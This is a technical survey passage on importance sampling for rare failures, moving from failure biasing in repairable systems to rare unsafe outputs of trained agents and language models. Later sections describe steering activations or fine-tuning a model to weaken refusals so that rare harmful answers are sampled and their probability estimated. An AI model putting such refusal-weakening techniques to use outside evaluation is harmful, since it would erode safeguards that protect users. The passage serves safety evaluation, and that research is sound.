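The simpler version of Path-ZVA sets v(x) = ε^d(x), where d(x) is the lowest order of any path from x to failure. Reijsbergen and colleagues prove that this version has bounded relative error. If its relative error does not vanish, it also has bounded normal approximation, so its confidence intervals remain reliable as ε shrinks. The fuller version sets v(x) to the total probability of the lowest-order paths from x to failure and has vanishing relative error.

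In their first deferred-repair system, only one cycle in 51 begins with a type 1 failure, but the probability of system failure is then about 50ε, compared with about ε after a type 2 failure. Both probabilities are of order 1 in ε, so the simpler version treats them as equal and leaves the first step at its original probabilities. One cycle in 51 therefore gives an estimate of about 50ε, and the rest give about ε. The relative variance is about 12, which implies an interval of ±6.8% from 10,000 cycles, close to the published ±6.6% to ±6.8% at small ε. The fuller version begins half the cycles with each type of failure, and its intervals are narrower than ±0.01%.

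A very small relative error can make it impossible to compute a confidence interval. On the harder deferred-repair system at ε = 10⁻⁵, all 10,000 records of the fuller version were identical, so the sample variance was zero, although the estimate was accurate.

The backward search gives the total probability of the main paths, so the simulation only has to estimate the rest. One method records 0 for every cycle that follows a main path and adds the known total at the end. On the first deferred-repair system at ε = 0.1, this widened the interval from ±0.009% to ±0.23%, because the records had been nearly constant and were now mostly 0 with a few rare exceptions. A second method also computes how often the simulation takes a main path, discards those cycles, and averages the others. Its interval was ±0.002%, but there is nothing to average if every cycle follows a main path.

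### Tests on repairable systems

The most direct comparison with balanced failure biasing uses a system with two component types and four units of each. One unit of each type operates at a time and fails at rate ε, and the system fails when all four units of either type are down. The table shows 95% intervals.

| ε | Balanced failure biasing | Path-ZVA, orders only | Path-ZVA, main paths |
|---|---|---|---|
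| 0.1 | ±1.00% | ±0.12% | ±0.10% |
| 0.01 | ±1.46% | ±0.04% | ±0.03% |
| 0.001 | ±1.55% | ±0.01% | ±0.01% |
| 0.0001 | ±1.54% | below ±0.01% | below ±0.01% |

The error of balanced failure biasing levels off, as Shahabuddin's theorem implies, while the error of Path-ZVA keeps falling. At ε = 0.01, balanced failure biasing would need more than 2,000 times as many cycles to match Path-ZVA's error.

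Reijsbergen and colleagues report a sample of 10,000 cycles, which is too small to give such narrow intervals for balanced failure biasing, as it was for direct simulation. With ρ = 0.5, the scheme takes each of the two main paths with probability 1/128, so the relative variance is 63 and 10,000 cycles would give an interval of ±16%. The published intervals are consistent with a million cycles.

They then used Path-ZVA to compare repair policies for the distributed database, in which disks take much longer to repair than processors and controllers. At ε = 0.003, γ was about 1.5·10⁻⁶ with a separate technician for each type of part. A single technician who repaired processors first did equally well. When the technician repaired disks first, or took parts in the order they failed, γ was about seven times higher, because a second processor or controller could fail while the technician was busy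 with a disk.

The model checker PRISM solved three of these models numerically and was much faster than Path-ZVA. With separate technicians and ε = 0.01, Path-ZVA took about 25 minutes to simulate 10,000 cycles and gave an interval of ±1.4%. PRISM did not solve the model in which parts are repaired in order of failure, because its modelling language has no lists to record the order. Path-ZVA analysed this model in under a minute, to within ±2.5% at ε = 0.003.

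Reijsbergen and colleagues measured efficiency relative to direct simulation on Carrasco's models, using a measure that combines the width of the confidence interval with total computing time. They tested two versions of the database model, one with failure rates all of the same order and one with failure rates of two different orders.

| Method | Database, one order | Database, two orders | Control system |
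|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced failure biasing | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Path-ZVA, orders only | 1,179 | 1,011 | 610 |
| Path-ZVA, main paths | 1,848 | 888 | 3,627 |
| Carrasco's 2006 scheme, as published | 268 | 285 | 8,113 |
| Carrasco's 2006 scheme, recalculated | 1,300 | 1,500 | 43,000 |

The last row applies their own formula to the intervals and running times they list, and the results are about five times higher than the published ones. By these figures, Carrasco's scheme roughly matches Path-ZVA on the database and is about twelve times more efficient on the control system, though the earlier caveat about different hardware applies. On the control system, Path-ZVA's searches took about eight minutes and the simulation that followed took two. The figures in the control system column are also rough, because the baseline, direct simulation, had an interval of ±51%.

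### Does balanced failure biasing save time?

According to the table, balanced failure biasing is not worth using on any of the three models. Yet in 2001 Nicola and colleagues reported that it reduced the total effort by a factor of 415 on the IBM computing system. The systems are similar, since the number of states in Carrasco's database fits four types with two units each and six clusters of four disks, which is the layout of IBM's balanced computer.

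The two studies give roughly similar relative variances per biased cycle. The figure was about 53 in 2001, and the 2018 interval for the database implies about 160.

The results conflict on how much computation a biased cycle takes. It took about 0.4 times as much as a direct cycle in 2001 and nearly 1,200 times as much in 2018. Reijsbergen and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the length of the cycles at ρ = 0.5, but cycle length can account for only a small part of it.

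Suppose the program keeps the biasing on until every component works again. The number of failed components then goes up or down with equal probability at each step, between 0 and 32. If we ignore the occasional failure that triggers another, such a cycle has about 64 transitions on average. A direct cycle usually has two, so the biased cycle is about 32 times longer. The remaining factor of almost 40 must come from each transition taking longer. One possible cause is that a biased run keeps entering new states, for which the program must work out the possible transitions, while a direct run keeps returning to the same few states. Reijsbergen and colleagues say that they had not optimized their code for speed.

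If a transition took the same computing time under both methods, balanced failure biasing would be about 11 times more efficient than direct simulation on this database, instead of three times less efficient. The theory cannot determine which method is more efficient on a given system. Even the relative efficiency that Tuffin and colleagues defined, which includes computing time, stays bounded away from 0 whether a biased cycle takes 30 or 1,200 times as long as a direct one.

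Users can shorten the cycles by switching the biasing off at the first system failure, as the IBM group did, which removes most of the long excursions. They can also use a smaller ρ. At ρ = 0.3, a chain with one component down needs about 2.5 further transitions on average to return to state 0, compared with about 63 at ρ = 0.5. The two-failure paths that cause most system failures in these models include only one biased step after state 0, so lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise their contribution to the second moment by a factor of only 1.7.

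## The present: from component failures to rare failures of stochastic policies

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. An agent with a stochastic policy chooses at random, with fixed probabilities in each state, as a language model does when it samples the next piece of text. A well-trained agent, like a highly reliable machine, may fail so rarely that ordinary testing never shows a failure.

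The two problems have the same form when the agent acts in a known Markov decision process. This is a model that gives the probability T(y | x, a) of moving from state x to state y after action a. If the policy picks action a in state x with probability π(a | x), the agent and its environment together form a Markov chain:

$$P(x,y)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,T(y\mid x,a).$$

Let state 0 be a safe state that the agent keeps returning to, such as a robot standing upright. Then γ is the probability that the agent fails before it returns to state 0. Unlikely actions and outside disturbances correspond to component failures, and recovery corresponds to repair. The formulas for the weight and the second moment apply unchanged, but the guarantee of bounded relative error also depends on the assumptions of the reliability model.

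### Testing the assumptions

The program needs transition probabilities to compute weights, though often not all of them. If it changes only the agent's choice of actions, the environment's probabilities appear in both P and Q and cancel. The weight of a run is then

$$L=\prod_{j}\frac{\pi(a_j\mid x_{j-1})}{\pi_Q(a_j\mid x_{j-1})},$$

where π_Q is the policy used in the simulation. A tester with full access to a language model can compute this weight exactly, because the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) before sampling one. A tester who sees only the finished text cannot. Disturbances from the environment are harder to handle because someone has to estimate how likely they are. If a failure takes three disturbances and the estimate of their probability is 10 percent too low, the estimate of γ is about 27 percent too low, however good the simulation is.

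The theory also assumes that each failure rate has a known order in ε. Balanced failure biasing does not use these orders, but the analyst must still identify which transitions count as failures. This is obvious for a machine, but a trained policy may have action probabilities anywhere from 0.5 down to 10⁻¹², with no gap between ordinary and rare actions. The analyst must also choose how the policy's fixed probabilities depend on ε, as with a real machine.

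A policy often cannot recover from its mistakes. A robot may regain its balance after a stumble, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot restore it. A language model's state is all the text so far, so it never returns to an earlier state while writing an answer. It starts afresh only with the next answer, so each answer is one cycle, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long. If recovery is possible but slow, the chain may have high-probability cycles like those under deferred repair.

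The number of failure transitions also matters, because balanced failure biasing divides ρ equally among them. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. Suppose that the failure is one specific sequence of three tokens and that the program treats every token as a possible failure transition. With ρ = 0.5, it would sample the sequence about once in 10¹⁵ runs. Direct simulation would do better unless the model itself produced the sequence even more rarely.

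### An agent that slips

A small example shows how much the failure probability depends on recovery. An agent performs a task of 100 steps and slips at each step with probability p = 10⁻⁴, independently of the other steps. Nothing undoes a slip, and the task fails after three slips. There are 161,700 ways to choose three steps out of 100, so the task fails with probability about 1.6·10⁻⁷.

Suppose the simulation raises the slip probability to q at every step. A run with exactly three slips has probability p³(1 − p)⁹⁷ under P and q³(1 − q)⁹⁷ under Q, wherever the slips occur, so all such runs have the same weight. Runs with more than three slips account for about 0.2 percent of γ, and even less of the second moment, so we can ignore them.

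Let Q₃ be the probability of exactly three slips under Q. Since the estimator is unbiased, the common weight must be about γ/Q₃. The second moment is then (γ/Q₃)² · Q₃ = γ²/Q₃, and dividing by γ² gives the relative second moment:

$$\frac{E_Q[(\text{record})^2]}{\gamma^2}\approx\frac{1}{Q_3}=\frac{1}{161{,}700\;q^3(1-q)^{97}}.$$

| Slip probability in the simulation | Relative second moment | Runs for ±10% |
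|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (direct simulation) | 6·10⁶ | 2.4 billion |
| 0.01 | 16 | 5,900 |
| 0.03 | 4.4 | 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 170 | 65,000 |
| 0.5 | 8·10²⁴ | 3·10²⁷ |

Failure biasing with ρ = 0.5 would use a slip probability of 0.5. Almost every simulated task then fails, but with about 50 slips, whereas real failures nearly always involve exactly three. A million runs would usually give an estimate below 10⁻⁷⁰. Stopping each run at the third slip hardly helps. The relative second moment is still about 5·10²³, because in many real failures the third slip comes late in the task, and the simulation almost never gets that far with fewer than three slips.

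The best value of q is 3/100, the number of slips in a typical failure divided by the number of steps. This value is too high for longer tasks. With 1,000 steps, q = 0.03 gives a relative second moment of about 3·10⁹, compared with about 6,500 for direct simulation. Lowering q to 0.003 brings the second moment back to about 4.

Now suppose the agent recovers from a slip at the next step unless it slips again, and the task fails only after three slips in a row. As in the reliability model, the program skips steps on which nothing happens, so each cycle begins with a slip. The agent then fails if it slips on both of the next two steps, so γ = p² = 10⁻⁸. If the program raises the slip probability to 0.5 after the first slip, a quarter of all cycles end in failure and the relative second moment is 4, however small p is.

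The length of the task no longer affects the simulation either, because only γ needs to be simulated. In a task of 100 steps, three slips in a row can begin at any of 98 steps, so the task fails with probability about 98pγ, or 10⁻¹⁰.

Raising the slip probability to a constant works in the second task but fails badly in the first. The method needs recovery to usually come soon, so that there are few biased steps between visits to state 0. The program must also restart the weight at 1 after each recovery. If it carried a single weight through all 100 steps and biased every one of them, the relative second moment in the second task would exceed 10²⁶. Without regeneration, the bias has to shrink as the run gets longer, and choosing it well requires knowing how many slips a typical failure takes.

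### Learning the bias in a formal model

Statistical model checking is closest to the original setting. It simulates a formal model many times and checks whether each run has a given property. In *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012) apply importance sampling to models with too many states to list. They describe a model by a small number of commands, such as "a component of type 3 fails", and give each command one multiplier for its rate. The cross-entropy method then adjusts the multipliers over repeated batches of runs.

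Their repair model has six types of component, with three to seven units of each, and 40,320 states. All failure rates are small multiples of ε = 0.001. The property is that every unit of some type fails before the system returns to its initial state, so its probability is γ. With 10,000 runs per batch, the average estimate was 1.7 percent below the exact value, and the variance was more than 10⁵ times smaller than under direct simulation.

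The component type with only three units causes most system failures. With ρ = 0.5, balanced failure biasing samples the loss of those three units in a row with probability 1/6 × 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/864. The rates imply that γ is a few times 10⁻⁷, so balanced failure biasing would reduce the variance by a factor of a few thousand. The learned multipliers reduced it far more, although they come without a proof of bounded relative error. The system is balanced, so it does not test the method on failure rates of different orders of magnitude.

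The algorithm needs some successful runs before it can learn anything. To get them, Jégourel and colleagues suggest starting from random multipliers or raising the obviously small rates, as simple failure biasing does. If a command appears in no successful run of a batch, they halve its multiplier instead of setting it to 0.

In a second test, on a chemical system with about 10¹⁵ states, the first multipliers seemed to give a very low variance, but later batches showed that this was wrong. As with simple failure biasing, the early runs had probably missed decisive paths. Jégourel and colleagues suggest confidence bounds based on coupling Markov chains as a possible remedy, but these apply only to a restricted class of models and properties.

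### Biasing only the start of a run

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind estimated how often failures occur in trained agents for which no formal model is available. They tested a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which fails if it falls. The tester can choose the initial condition, such as the shape of the track, but cannot control or observe the randomness that follows.

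The simulation therefore changes only the distribution of initial conditions. Let p(x) be the original probability of initial condition x and f(x) the probability that the agent fails from there. Sampling x with probability q(x) instead gives the second moment

$$\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,f(x),$$

which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). The square root appears because the outcome is still random once x is fixed. If x determined the outcome, f would be 0 or 1 everywhere, and the formula would reduce to the zero-variance choice. If instead the agent were equally likely to fail from every x, the best q would equal p and the method would gain nothing over direct simulation.

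The function f is unknown, so the group trained a neural network to predict it. The final humanoid agent failed only once in about 110,000 episodes, too rarely for the network to learn from. The group therefore trained the network on earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often, assuming that they failed in similar ways to the final one.

The group counted the episodes each method needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three 95 percent of the time. For the car, this took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with direct simulation. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 with the predictor and 510,000 with direct simulation. The predictor gave a much larger speedup for finding a single failure, with a median of 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

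These figures differ because a method can reach failures without sampling them in the right proportions. Uesato and colleagues warn that if the network underestimates the danger of some initial conditions, a limited sample will often give too low a failure probability. As a safeguard, they suggest also running direct simulation and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures, which at most doubles the computing time.

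Because the method biases each run only once, its weight does not build up over the episode, as it can when a method biases every step. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes an estimator that biases every step, for a robot policy that fails about once in 2,800 runs. Its weight is the product of one factor per step. The sampling distribution includes a small share of the original distribution, so that no possible scenario has probability 0.

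*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to obtain a guarantee for a finite number of runs. If a fraction α of all runs comes from the original distribution, no weight exceeds 1/α, so the second moment is at most γ/α. In the first slip example with q = 0.5, leaving half the runs unbiased would mean needing at most roughly twice as many runs as direct simulation. The guarantee holds for any system, but it does not by itself ensure an improvement over direct simulation.

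### Rare inputs to language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler case in which only the input is random. The model always outputs its top-ranked token, and the task is to estimate how often random inputs produce a given token. They used transformers (the usual architecture of language models) with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model at the time. For each of eight input distributions, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs of the model. They calculated the reference values from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, which give only about four occurrences of the rarest tokens.

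One form of importance sampling changes the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to find tokens that favor the target output. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together. In tests, the first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Both beat methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations, or to its scores for the possible outputs, and extrapolate to the rare event.

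Wu and Hilton also describe a case in which importance sampling cannot work. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, so a sampler would record only zeros. Yet treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

A milder form of this problem occurs in ordinary models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that both importance sampling methods often returned exactly 0 for the rarest tokens. They instead applied a form of splitting to the model's activations, where it can approach the rare event gradually. Its estimates were closer to the true values than those of the best earlier activation method, which tended to overestimate. However, the splitting method samples from a distribution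 fitted to the activations, so its estimates can be biased where the fit is poor.

### Rare answers to a fixed question

In ordinary use, a language model samples its answers, so the same question can produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests, according to an automated judge. When it sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

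To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the group simulates a less safe version of the model. They add a vector to its internal activations that makes refusals less likely, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They use the cross-entropy method to set the strength of the change. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including estimates of probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The reference values came from 10,000 samples per request. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, that many samples contain only one harmful answer on average, so the comparison is more informative for larger probabilities.

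They use two methods to control the weights. The first mixes the altered and original models at every token, which keeps each factor of the weight below 1/α, where α is the original model's share. Over 100 tokens with α = 0.5, however, the bound on the weight is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Mixing whole answers would keep the bound at 2. The second method uses the altered model for the first part of an answer and the original model for the rest. This limits the number of biased steps, much as the IBM group did by switching off failure biasing after a system failure.

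Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went on to estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. They simulate a copy of the model after adjusting its weights (its trained parameters) to make the event more likely. Training uses a smooth substitute for the event, so it can begin before the event has occurred. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the program strengthens the penalty when a few samples start to dominate the estimate.

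The group tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, choosing events whose probabilities they could check independently. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct simulation, including the cost of training. However, on GPT-2 with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁵, but far from the ±10% used as a standard in reliability.

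Yang and colleagues also explain why the function h in the zero-variance formula can't be computed exactly for a language model in practice. Its value for a partial answer is a sum over all continuations, and with GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens.

Other recent methods keep the original model and change how they use its samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shifts computing time toward promising partial answers as the model writes them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics, including a random walk through complete answers. In tests by Yang and colleagues, that random walk found no examples of events less likely than about 10⁻⁵.

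### Extrapolating to more questions

When a company wants to know whether any of a million users will get a dangerous answer, both the questions and the answers are random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of questions instead of using importance sampling. For each question, they measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behavior and convert it to the score −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of questions above a given score decreases roughly linearly with that score. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

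In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the worst case among 90,000 questions, based on a sample of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes tested, forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time. They were too low about a third of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores was too low 72 percent of the time.

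The method assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and the group checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. It could also miss a rarer kind of question that is absent from the sample, just as a run of simple failure biasing can miss the valve in the cooling system. Measuring the probabilities can take a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues suggested using importance sampling for that step. Angell and colleagues later combined the two methods in this way.

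### How much of the theory carries over

These studies take little directly from failure biasing. Jégourel and colleagues cite Shahabuddin's 1994 paper, but their subject is formal models. Uesato and colleagues cite general books on rare events, one co-edited by Tuffin, and Wu and Hilton cite nothing on failure biasing. The newer methods resemble failure biasing in that they make failures more frequent and correct with weights, but they draw on other sources. Angell and colleagues build on cross-entropy and mixture sampling, Parulekar and Liu build on splitting, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites subset simulation, a relative of splitting. *Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation via Neural Network-Driven Importance Sampling* (2026) is the closest in form. It trains a neural network to supply the function h in the zero-variance formula for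 a known chain.

There are good reasons to think learned policies lack the structure the theory uses. Yang and colleagues argue that the classical methods depend on strong modelling assumptions and a small number of adjustable parameters, while a language model's probabilities at each token depend on everything before it. For a machine, an engineer can at least count the components that still have to fail. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that a conversation has no natural measure of how close it is to a safety failure, so its method learns one from data.

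But the theory also shows that a guarantee would require a sampler to reach every important kind of failure with a probability that does not become tiny as failures get rarer, and its weights must not build up over a long run. Current methods for language models are designed to meet both conditions, but they measure success using only the samples they drew. Yang and colleagues, for example, adjust their penalty using the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. Like the sample variance, this measure can look acceptable even when the sample is missing an important kind of failure.

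The objection is convincing against balanced failure biasing itself. Giving each of 50,000 tokens an equal share of the probability is useless, and no theorem in the reliability literature covers a single long answer from a language model. Any replacement must still meet the requirements, because they follow from the formula for the second moment and not from any special property of machines. Developers can also supply some of the missing structure, for example by having an agent work in short stages, with a check that restores a known state after each one. A tester can then estimate the failure probability one stage at a time, with the weight starting again at 1 in each stage.
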